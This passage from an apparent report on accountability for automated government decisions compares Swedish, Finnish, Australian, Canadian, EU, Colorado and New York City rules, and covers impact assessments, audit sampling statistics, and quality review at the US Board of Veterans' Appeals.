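Sweden has almost none of Finland's restrictions on automated decisions. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, provides that one official may make a decision alone, several may make it jointly, or the authority may make it automatically. The section does not exclude discretionary cases or learning systems, and it does not require a deployment decision or a list of responsible staff. Mäntylä and colleagues find the contrast between Sweden's minor changes and Finland's detailed restrictions notable because the two countries have such similar legal cultures.

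The Swedish approach has some merit. An authority that automates must still act lawfully and impartially, and people can still appeal, so the legislature may have seen no need to add duties for automated decisions. The provision will also still apply as software changes. But it only makes the automated decision valid. Each authority must work out for itself which of its staff should have found the twelvefold rule. The Finnish tax authority's process owners are an example of what an authority may come up with on its own.

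### Whether a computer's output is a decision

An Australian case shows why it matters whether an automated decision is valid. In 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, a letter that appeared to accept about 839,000 Australian dollars as full settlement. He paid, but the office later maintained that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and had not read it before it went out.

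In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in Australia's Full Federal Court held that there had been no decision to forgo the interest. In their view, a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion mentally and express it outwardly, and no official had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that automated systems were challenging the expectation that a human mind makes each decision, and thought an authority should not be able to disown something it had issued in the form of a decision.

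This case is a limited guide to automated decisions, because the court was dealing with a form letter that did not say what the officer had intended, and no software had weighed Mr Pintarich's circumstances and granted his request. Still, the majority's test creates a problem for any agency that automates decisions without a statute authorising it to do so. Applied to the example agency, the test could mean that the woman had a letter refusing her money but no decision to appeal against. The 70,000 people with letters granting their claims might have no decision either, which would matter more to them if the agency changed its mind.

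Australian statutes often avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act, the Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange for computer programs under his or her control to make decisions, and the act treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. The Migration Act contains a similar rule for the minister. The claimant therefore has a decision to challenge and an officeholder to bring the challenge against. Under the majority's test in Pintarich, she could not be sure of either.

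The Secretary is as remote from the individual claim as the Finnish director general was, and attributing the decision to the Secretary is just as artificial. But deeming the decision to be the Secretary's only determines whose decision a tribunal reviews, and the tribunal can set the decision aside without finding that the Secretary did anything wrong. The Finnish bill tried to assign personal blame by the same method, which is much harder to justify.

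Deeming also does not make the output correct or lawful. It could not have made Robodebt lawful, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income. The problem grows when a statute extends automation to matters of judgement. A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme covers "evaluative determinations". If "evaluative" has its usual meaning, these decisions require somebody to weigh a person's circumstances. Germany's section 35a would exclude many of them from automation, and Finland would require a person to do the weighing first. A legislature can declare that the Secretary made such a decision, but that does not give a disabled person the reasons for it, because nobody weighed their circumstances.

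### Holding an official who never sees a case

Suppose the example agency kept Finnish-style records, and they named four people who had a role in the system but had not opened the woman's file. An analyst wrote the twelvefold rule and documented it as a correct reading of the statute. A tester tried it on two hundred invented claimants, all with steady salaries. The head of benefits signed the deployment decision. A quality controller received a monthly report on refusals that officials had reversed after a challenge.

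Each of them can still answer a question about the refusal. The analyst can explain why she thought the statute allowed the rule, and the tester why nobody on his list had irregular pay. The head of benefits can say whether she read the test report. The quality controller is perhaps the most open to blame, since he may have seen the same kind of reversal month after month and told nobody. These are acts and omissions in the sense of section 118, and a court or an ombudsman can judge them, whether or not punishing any of the four would do much good. The records contain no explanation of why the agency refused this particular woman, beyond the fact that the rule applied to her.

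Fault is not always so easy to divide. The analyst's rule may have been reasonable for the people she had been told about, and the tester may have had only a week. Finnish doctrine on official accountability recognises neither joint responsibility nor the responsibility of the authority as a whole, so an error to which four people each contributed a little may leave nobody liable. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, which remains even when each person has a defined role.

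Naming who answers for a decision is harder when one automated system relies on another's output. In 2015 the Finnish social insurance institution's software miscounted a student's time at university because it ignored his absence for military service. The tax authority's software used the result and denied him a deduction he was entitled to. He noticed several years later, and the insurance institution had trouble finding out what had gone wrong. In 2019 it issued a corrected decision by hand, which did not mention or explain the automated one. Even perfect records at the tax authority would have shown that its own software had worked as intended.

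Little is known yet about how the 2023 law works in such cases, and Customs had until the end of October 2024 to make its older systems comply. The agencies also write the records themselves. If the example agency's list contained only the analyst and the tester, they could be blamed for a director's decision to cut the testing short, much as the detective was blamed in Detroit. The published deployment decision gives some protection against this, provided the person who signs it is senior enough to have refused.

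## Impact assessments before a system is used

An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may harm and how the organisation will limit that harm. Lawmakers who require one want the organisation to look for problems before it uses the system, whereas the officials on a Finnish agency's list answer for the software once it is running. Green's proposed report justifying an algorithm would be a demanding example of an impact assessment.

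Canada's federal government has required these assessments since 2019. Departments must also publish them, so outsiders can see both the questions and the consequences of the answers.

### Canada's questionnaire

The rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is the staff of a committee of ministers that oversees the government's administration. The directive applies to any system that makes an administrative decision about a client, including simple rules-based software, so it would cover the twelvefold rule. It also applies to software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms. A Finnish agency can avoid the special safeguards by putting an officer at the end of the process, but a Canadian department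 cannot avoid the directive that way.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the assessment. Her staff fill in an online questionnaire when they begin designing the system and again before it goes live, and they publish the second version. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 52 of those points come from questions about the effects on people, 55 from questions about the data, and 62 from questions about the project, the technology and the type of decision.

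Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks its data, how it protects privacy, and whether it keeps records and offers a way to challenge decisions. If the answers earn at least 80 per cent of those points, staff deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
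|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software | Nobody specified |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Software | Nobody specified |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board |

Other duties also increase with the impact level. At Level I a department need only publish a general explanation of common results, while at Level IV it must explain each refusal to the person concerned and give its own staff recurring training. These duties come from the April 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that further amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, so the approvals in particular may now be stricter. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal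 for adapting an American risk framework to Canada.

Canada uses both kinds of accountability. Software may decide alone when the stakes are modest, and a person must decide the other cases. The directive sets no minimum time for that person to spend on a case, so a cursory check can satisfy its wording, as it can with Article 22. At Level III, however, the department must train the officer.

### What one point can change

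Suppose the example agency's software scores 95 points for risk, which is 56 per cent of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, so an outside expert must review the system, the head of the agency must approve it, and an officer must make the final decision on all 100,000 claims. These requirements would cost the agency much of the money it hoped to save.

The team has also scored 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79 per cent, so it gets no deduction. Suppose somebody then remembers a meeting with a claimants' group that the team forgot to enter, and it is worth one point. With 62 points, the team passes 80 per cent and takes 15 per cent off the risk score, which falls to just under 81, or 48 per cent of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, so the head of the agency no longer has to approve it. The software may now refuse claims by itself, even though it still multiplies the woman's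 overdue wages by twelve.

The deduction can move any system with a risk score from 87 to 99 points out of Level III. There is a reasonable case for some deduction, because an agency with good records and a working appeal route can catch some of the mistakes an officer would have caught. But this deduction is all or nothing, and the people who want the system mark the answers themselves.

The Secretariat also tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A team that cannot say whether it has a safeguard therefore gets no credit for it, but a team that doesn't know about a risk gets a lower risk score. If the agency's team did not know how the software treated various groups of claimants, and 12 of its 95 points depended on the answers, it would record 83 points and reach Level II without any deduction. If it found out, it would record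 95 points and, without a deduction, be placed at a higher level.

The twelvefold rule would probably do well in the part of the questionnaire about the algorithm, because it does not learn from data and anyone can explain it in a sentence. The team would need someone who knows that employers sometimes pay late in order to see the danger. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the scheme at the Secretariat, makes a similar point in *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). IT departments often carried out the early assessments, and he doubted that technical staff without a background in law or social effects were equipped to do so. He and a colleague thought that mixed teams had improved the results.

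### The visa system on paper and on Reddit

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of this system, and the outside review of it, with what applicants wrote online.

As described, the system looks careful. It sorts applications by complexity and, for some routine ones, decides that the applicant meets the eligibility rules. An officer still checks whether there is some other reason to keep the person out. Only officers refuse applications, much as at Finnish Customs. The officers do not learn the sorting rules or see the software's analysis, so they can hardly defer to it, but they are also unlikely to notice if one of its rules is wrong. The department's assessment answers put the system at Level II. The department rated the effect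 on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the software sorts and approves but never refuses.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model, a decision tree that sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The reviewers praised it for being easy to follow but also suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review led to a public exchange of reasons, but it dealt mainly with the modelling and only a little with how officers decide.

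To learn the applicants' perspective, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. They used software to group the posts by theme into 42 clusters and closely read the three about visitor visas, which contained about 5 per cent of the posts.

Many of these applicants were trying to work out what the department wanted. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the department refused him partly for insufficient finances. Others asked whether an American visa would speed things up, or how much money to show in the bank. The assessment describes the algorithm as easy to interpret, but gives little detail about which features of an application count and notes that many supporting documents are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call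 for a long written answer.

Applicants also wrote at length about waiting. Some compared their own wait with the official processing time, which had risen from around 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment misses this harm because it rates the decision and treats a refusal as reversible. They add that faster handling of routine cases most helps people whose applications were already simple.

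The third difference they report is between countries. The official documents describe one procedure for everyone, while applicants believe that their nationality and where they apply affect how the department treats them.

The study is weaker as evidence about the software. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of applicants, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, and their posts describe refusals and delays in the visa process as a whole. Officers made the refusals, and the posts do not reveal how much longer, if at all, the sorting made anyone wait, so they cannot establish that Level II was the wrong rating. They do show that an assessment can satisfy its reviewers and still leave applicants guessing. Publishing the exact tests carries the risk that German tax offices guard against, but Das and colleagues think the guessing may itself encourage people to embellish their applications.

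### Who can stop a system

No score on the Canadian questionnaire rules out using a system. A high score requires a human decision-maker and approval for the system, but at Level III the approval comes from the department's own deputy head, who may well have asked for the software. The department needs outside approval only at Level IV. The example agency scored 95 points and would need about 129 to reach that level.

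The outside experts who review a system cannot block its use. They can come from universities, other government bodies, campaign groups or private contractors. Under guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), the department that commissions the review selects them, so it can probably find a friendly reviewer if it wants one. But it must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system starts, and experts who publicly sign a lenient review risk their reputations.

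Publishing assessments is the better answer to the complaint that departments assess their own systems. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye he was surprised to find an unusually detailed document with the assessment of a system that sorts applications to a youth work programme. The document analysed the system's effects by gender, age and other characteristics, information that lawyers had often requested without success. From it they learned, without having to win a case, that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. A lawyer who knows this can ask better questions about a client's refusal.

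The timing of publication limits what such readers can do. Departments sometimes published assessments only after launch, until the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) required them to publish first. But the directive sets no minimum interval between publication and launch. If the example agency published its assessment on Friday and switched the software on the following Monday, a claimants' group that spotted the twelvefold rule would have a weekend to object. By then the agency would also have paid for the software. Staff complete a first version of the questionnaire while they can still change the design cheaply, but they do not have to publish that version.

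Evidence about compliance is patchy. Soon after the directive was introduced, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had done. Kaye put the total at 22 by August 2024, with nearly half for the immigration department's systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in the government's first AI register, released in November 2025. Most of these are internal tools, many of which make no decisions about clients, and some were still in development, so the difference between the two totals is not the number of missed assessments. Calculating a compliance rate would require a count of the systems that fall under the directive.

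The government can use any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows against institutions or individuals that don't comply. In reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC stated in *CIMM* (2023) that neither the department nor any of its employees had ever been found in breach, and that it had a perfect score on the relevant questions in the government's review of its management. This is decent evidence that the department files its assessments, but it doesn't show whether the answers in them are correct. The team at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat can do only so much to make sure they are, since departments don't have to work with the team on their answers. People whom the Secretariat consulted for the directive's third review called for stronger oversight, better assessments and a check on whether the existing requirements were effective.

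Evidence that an assessment changed a system is even harder to find. Kaye describes assessments that improved over the years, but gives no example of a department that redesigned or abandoned a system because of one. In the visa case, reviewers suggested a more complex model, but the design stayed the same for a sensible reason. Some changes, including what would be the scheme's greatest successes, may leave almost no record, because officials who expect to publish an embarrassing answer can fix the problem or drop the idea before anyone outside hears of it.

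### Europe

If the example agency were in the European Union, Article 35 of the GDPR would already require it to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using automated processing to make decisions of this kind about people on a large scale. If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. But the organisation itself judges whether the remaining risk is high, and it does not have to consult the authority if it judges the risk acceptable.

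Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of a high-risk AI system. The organisation must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect and what harm they face. It must also describe its planned human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The assessment has no score, so a one-point difference cannot remove a duty, but the duties also don't increase with the danger as they do under Canada's levels.

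Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out this assessment. Banks and insurers must do so when they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sift job applications does not have to, although the act also treats recruitment software as high-risk. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it until December 2027 along with other high-risk duties, so there is no experience yet of how it works in practice.

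The organisation must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the EU AI Act, of the results of its assessment. The assessment needs no approval, and Article 27 does not make the organisation wait for a reply, but the regulator can use its general powers against a system it thinks is dangerous. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the assessment in an EU database.

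The example agency might have no obligations under Article 27, because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the twelvefold rule. The Act is therefore likely to miss a kind of error that Canada's directive at least covers.

### Colorado

Colorado tried to extend the duty to private business with a 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The law covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. An organisation using such a system would have had to assess it every year and within 90 days of a substantial change, with particular attention to discrimination. The state's attorney general could have demanded the assessments, but the public would have had no right to see them. Small employers were largely exempt.

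Businesses objected that the law would be expensive to follow and would discourage them from developing or using AI in the state, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. The replacement appears to have dropped the yearly assessment. It relies instead on telling people that software is involved and giving them a human review after an unfavourable decision.

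Replacing the annual assessment with human review on request isn't obviously a bad exchange for a rejected applicant. She would probably never have seen the assessment, and now she can ask a person to look at her case. But review on request helps only those who ask, which was Mashaw's complaint about welfare hearings. The annual assessment would have required companies to look for patterns that no single applicant could see. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody knows how many companies would have done this well.

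### Checking the forecast

An impact assessment is a forecast, and an organisation learns little from it without later comparing it with what happened. Canada's directive partly provides for this comparison by requiring departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems, update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes, and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. The questionnaire also covers how staff expect the system to perform against their targets.

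But the department chooses the targets. The example agency could promise decisions overnight instead of in three weeks, publish figures showing that it had kept its promise, and never count wrongful refusals. Suppose it also had to forecast errors, and predicted 300 wrongful refusals a year. If the true figure was 1,500, a parliamentary committee could ask the director to explain the difference, but only if somebody had checked enough refusals to find it.

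## Audits and sampling of decisions

The example agency cannot rely on complaints to learn how many people it wrongly refuses, because many of them will never complain. Somebody has to decide a sample of refusals again, which is an audit of decisions. The word "audit" also covers two different exercises. An audit of outcomes compares results across groups, such as men and women, without reopening any case. An audit of process examines whether the organisation followed its required procedures.

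If an auditor reviewing decisions opened the file of the woman with the overdue wages and asked what the payment was for, they would find that the agency should have paid her. An auditor reviewing the process might find nothing wrong, because the analyst documented the twelvefold rule, the tester ran the system on two hundred invented claimants, and the head of benefits signed the deployment decision.

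An audit of outcomes could miss her too. Suppose half the claimants are women and all 1,500 wrongful refusals fall on women. If the agency otherwise treats the sexes alike, it rightly refuses 14,250 men and 14,250 women, so it grants 71.5 per cent of the men's claims and 68.5 per cent of the women's. American employment lawyers divide the lower rate by the higher to get an "impact ratio", and by convention a ratio under 0.8 suggests discrimination. The agency's ratio is 0.96, so this test would not flag it. Audits of outcomes are still useful because they need only totals and can reveal patterns that no single file would show.

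### What a sample of 500 can show

Suppose one in twenty of a year's 30,000 refusals is wrong, and an auditor draws 500 of them at random and re-decides each one correctly. She should find about 25 wrong refusals, though chance will usually make the number a little higher or lower. The standard error measures this variation. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to just under one percentage point when p is 0.05 and n is 500. About 95 samples in 100 give a result within two standard errors of the true rate, so she will probably report an error rate between 3 and 7 per cent, or between 900 and 2,100 people wrongly refused over the year.

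The range is wide, but narrow enough to test a forecast. If the agency had predicted 300 wrongful refusals, or 1 per cent, the auditor would expect about five in her sample, and a parliamentary committee that saw 25 would know the prediction was badly wrong. She would find it harder to tell whether the agency was improving. If the error rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent, 300 fewer people a year would be wrongly refused, but two yearly samples of 500 would differ by only about five cases, which chance alone often produces.

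The agency also needs to know what is causing the errors. The auditor draws one refusal in sixty, so each refusal has a 59 in 60 chance of not being drawn. If a fault affects 300 refusals, the chance that she draws none of them is (59/60)³⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If it affects 30, the chance is (59/60)³⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Refusals the fault affects | Expected number in a sample of 500 | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
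|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 99% | About 300 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 40% | About 2,850 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5% | About 19,000 |

To look for a fault that affects three people, the auditor would have to check nearly two-thirds of all refusals, which is close to the case-by-case review that the agency wanted to avoid. Even if a fault affects thirty people and the sample includes one of them, she may well record that case as a one-off, because a single odd case among 25 mistakes won't look like a pattern.

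She can do better if she already suspects a pattern. Suppose 1,000 of the refused claimants had a sudden jump in income, including all thirty people. If she drew 250 refusals from that thousand, she would almost certainly find several of the thirty. But she would need to suspect sudden jumps in income before she looked, which is a good reason to mix targeted and random selection, as Finnish Customs does. German law likewise requires tax offices to send officials some returns chosen at random.

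One officer spending half an hour per file could review 500 refusals in about six weeks, so expense is a weak reason for an agency not to sample its decisions.

The figures so far assume an auditor who makes no mistakes. The officer from the earlier example, who reverses 60 per cent of wrongful refusals and 5 per cent of rightful ones, would mark 15 of the 25 wrongful refusals as errors, along with about 24 of the 475 rightful ones. She would report an error rate of nearly 8 per cent, and most of the decisions she marked as errors would be correct. The usual precaution is to have two people decide each case separately, without seeing the software's answer, and a third settle their disagreements.

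The auditor also needs more information than the software had. If the file contains only a sum and a date, she will reach the same wrong answer as the software unless she calls the claimant or the employer. She also needs to ask whether each refusal was right under the statute. If she asks only whether the software applied the agency's rules, she will pass every refusal that the twelvefold rule caused, because the software applied that rule correctly.

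### Everyone outside the sample

The agency can pay the 25 people the auditor finds, but the other 1,475 still get nothing. She estimates their number in her report but does not name them. The woman with the overdue wages had a one-in-sixty chance of being in the sample.

To reach the others, the agency must trace each mistake to its cause and then search its records for everybody the same cause affected. Software can make this easier than it was with paper. A query could list every refusal in which the program multiplied a single payment by twelve, and staff could write to those claimants and ask what the payment was. This works only if the agency has kept the old version of the rule and the data it used. Some of the 1,500 errors will have causes that no query can find, such as a letter scanned into the wrong file.

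The agency also needs legal authority to reopen decisions after the deadline for challenging them has passed, and money to pay the arrears. A law that requires audits but doesn't require the agency to reopen past cases protects only future claimants. People who challenge a refusal can sometimes get it corrected on appeal, but most people affected by an audit's findings never challenged theirs.

### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

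Mashaw proposed in 1974 that agencies measure errors across the caseload and correct their causes, which assumes that an agency can check its own work. The best test of that assumption comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who dispute the government's first decision on their claims, mostly for disability compensation. About ninety judges decided the cases, so the Board is evidence about quality control rather than about software. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

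For nearly fifteen years the Board randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board said it aimed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

The attorneys saw a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way, and any later difference between them would be the effect of the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. It found no appreciable effect on appeals or on the cases that the court sent back, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

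*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by Daniel Ho and David Marcus for SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, compares the findings of the VA's reviewers with those of the court that hears veterans' appeals. In the same decisions, the court found defective reasoning six times as often as the reviewers did. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

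The three-quarters figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the approved decisions were bad, because veterans and their lawyers are more likely to appeal decisions that look weak. The comparison on the same decisions is stronger evidence, although the court had the advantage of reading them after lawyers had pointed out the flaws.

The Board reported accuracy rates of 91 to 95 per cent in its annual reports and at congressional hearings. The rate was the share of reviewed drafts in which the team had found no error, so each error it recorded made the Board look worse. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's ineffectiveness was "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in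 2018, and it reported an accuracy rate of 94 per cent for 2018.

David Ames, another co-author, had been chief of the office that ran the reviews. He says in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019) that talented attorneys were wasting their time on "an essentially arbitrary number". Ames had designed a pilot for a different kind of review, so he had a stake in the result, but the random comparison doesn't depend on his opinion.

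The experiment compared reviewed with unreviewed decisions, so it would miss any improvement that the reviews brought to both. Judges who knew that any draft might go to the reviewers may have taken more care with all of them, and the training that followed the reviews may have helped everyone. The court's high rate of sending cases back makes a large benefit of this kind doubtful, but it doesn't exclude a small one.

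In their companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that neither an agency's internal management nor the courts can secure accuracy alone. They propose combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the decisions, and management inside the agency. In *The New Due Process* (forthcoming 2027), Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer argue that the right to due process should cover how institutions ensure accuracy across large numbers of decisions, as well as each person's chance to be heard.

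This kind of review could achieve more at the example agency than it did at the Board, where a memorandum to a judge could correct only one draft. At the agency, a memorandum to the analyst could change the rule for everybody. But the agency would have just as strong an incentive to publish a good figure. If it had promised its minister 99 per cent accuracy, it would find it convenient for its auditors to check refusals against the software's rules instead of the statute.

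### Auditing the Board's own figures

Four years after the experiment appeared, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how the Board was checking its decisions. For *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), GAO staff examined the Board's records and interviewed its officials, judges and attorneys, but did not decide any veteran's appeal again.

The Board's sampling was respectable. Each month its attorneys reviewed about 137 cases under the old appeal rules and 164 under the new ones that took effect in 2019. The Board put the margin of error at five percentage points for monthly results and about 1.5 for annual results. In the 2022 financial year the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new rules, which gave an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent against a target of 92 per cent. GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of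 that year's 23,529 decisions under the new rules might have contained an error.

Nobody knew how many of those errors reached veterans, because judges could ignore the reviewers' memoranda and the Board did not record whether they had corrected their drafts. A single official calculated the accuracy rate, and no one checked the calculation. The Board had lost the data for two of the four years that GAO examined. When staff rebuilt the figures from old memoranda and emails, the results did not match the rates they had reported.

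The Board also defined errors narrowly. Its reviewers looked only for mistakes it considered "undebatable", and most of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could tell a judge about one. The court, meanwhile, was sending back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed. Inadequate explanation accounted for roughly three-quarters of the reasons the Board recorded for these returns.

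The Board replied that the court sent most of these cases back because lawyers for the two sides had agreed to it, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision. It added that the court reversed only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, and that veterans did not appeal against more than 92 per cent of decisions. The Board is right that a badly explained refusal may still be correct, but the veteran who receives it has not had the explanation that accountability requires. The number of people who don't appeal is also poor evidence of accuracy when an appeal can take years.

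GAO also wanted the Board to study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently, as the Social Security Administration does with maps that show whether an error is common to many judges or limited to one. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be independent. A benefits agency could not make this argument for its software, but it would learn little from a study of consistency, because the twelvefold rule treats everyone with late wages in exactly the same way.

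The Board says that more than one official has calculated the accuracy rate since January 2024, and that judges must now state in writing whether they accept the reviewers' criticism. GAO still lists all four of its recommendations as open, in status notes that run to October 2024. As an outside auditor, GAO could find and publish gaps in the Board's figures, but it could not order the Board to close them.

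### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires private employers, as well as its own agencies, to audit outcomes. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

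The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but does not check whether the tool rejected good applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.5 would comply by publishing the figure, though anyone suing for discrimination could use it as evidence.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can lease the same software and have different legal duties because one says it gives interviews as much weight as the score.

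*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what happened in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on recruitment sites for an audit report and a notice about automated tools. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about other work, such as warehouse or restaurant jobs.

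These low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might have hidden the report somewhere obscure, or might be ignoring the law. The public cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they could not calculate a violation rate without knowing how many had to comply. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

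The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would produce ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

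Keeping a bad audit quiet may be rational. Fines for one continuing violation are 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but job seekers seldom know enough to complain about a missing report.

Later counts are higher but still small. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had audits and that the city had not yet taken action against anyone. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every report published up to November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. Some employers had stopped using the tools. That may have spared some applicants a biased score, but nobody has shown that the people who now read the applications are fairer.

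In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling the enforcement "ineffective". According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The post also reports that the department received two complaints in two years. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose that it used AI or did not post an audit.

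DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI works on bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. There is no evidence yet that the promise has changed much.

Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that another state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A longer list is welcome, but it still leaves out any tools that agencies failed to report.

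### Who picks the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, meaning an expert with no financial interest in the employer or the result. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, so one who is too severe may not be hired again the next year. *Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime", partly because it does not clearly define who counts as independent.

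Experience with air pollution reporting justifies some suspicion of the New York figures. *Null Compliance* cites studies that found systematic false reporting by companies and by the outside auditors who were supposed to check them. It could not establish whether anyone had manipulated the figures in New York.

As one remedy, the regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on everyone it regulates, and repeat a few of their audits. But payment is only part of the problem. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were salaried and had no clients to lose, yet they worked for an institution that wanted a high score. The most critical findings about the Board and New York came from GAO, the Comptroller and university researchers, none of whom the audited body had chosen.

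Even an independent auditor can lack information, because most employers lease their hiring tools and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's software or training data. New York lets employers pool their results if they use the same vendor, so several may publish the same report. The 18 employers in the Cornell study had only 13 different reports. An applicant may therefore read ratios that mostly describe other companies' candidates.

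How much access an auditor needs depends on what she is auditing. Impact ratios require little more than a table of results, provided somebody has checked it. An auditor who re-decides refused claims needs complete case files and permission to contact claimants, and she can tell that the woman's claim was wrongly refused without reading any code. She needs the code, or at least the written rules, to learn why the refusal was wrong and who else was affected. If the example agency bought its software from a supplier whose contract keeps the rules secret, the auditor may never find out.

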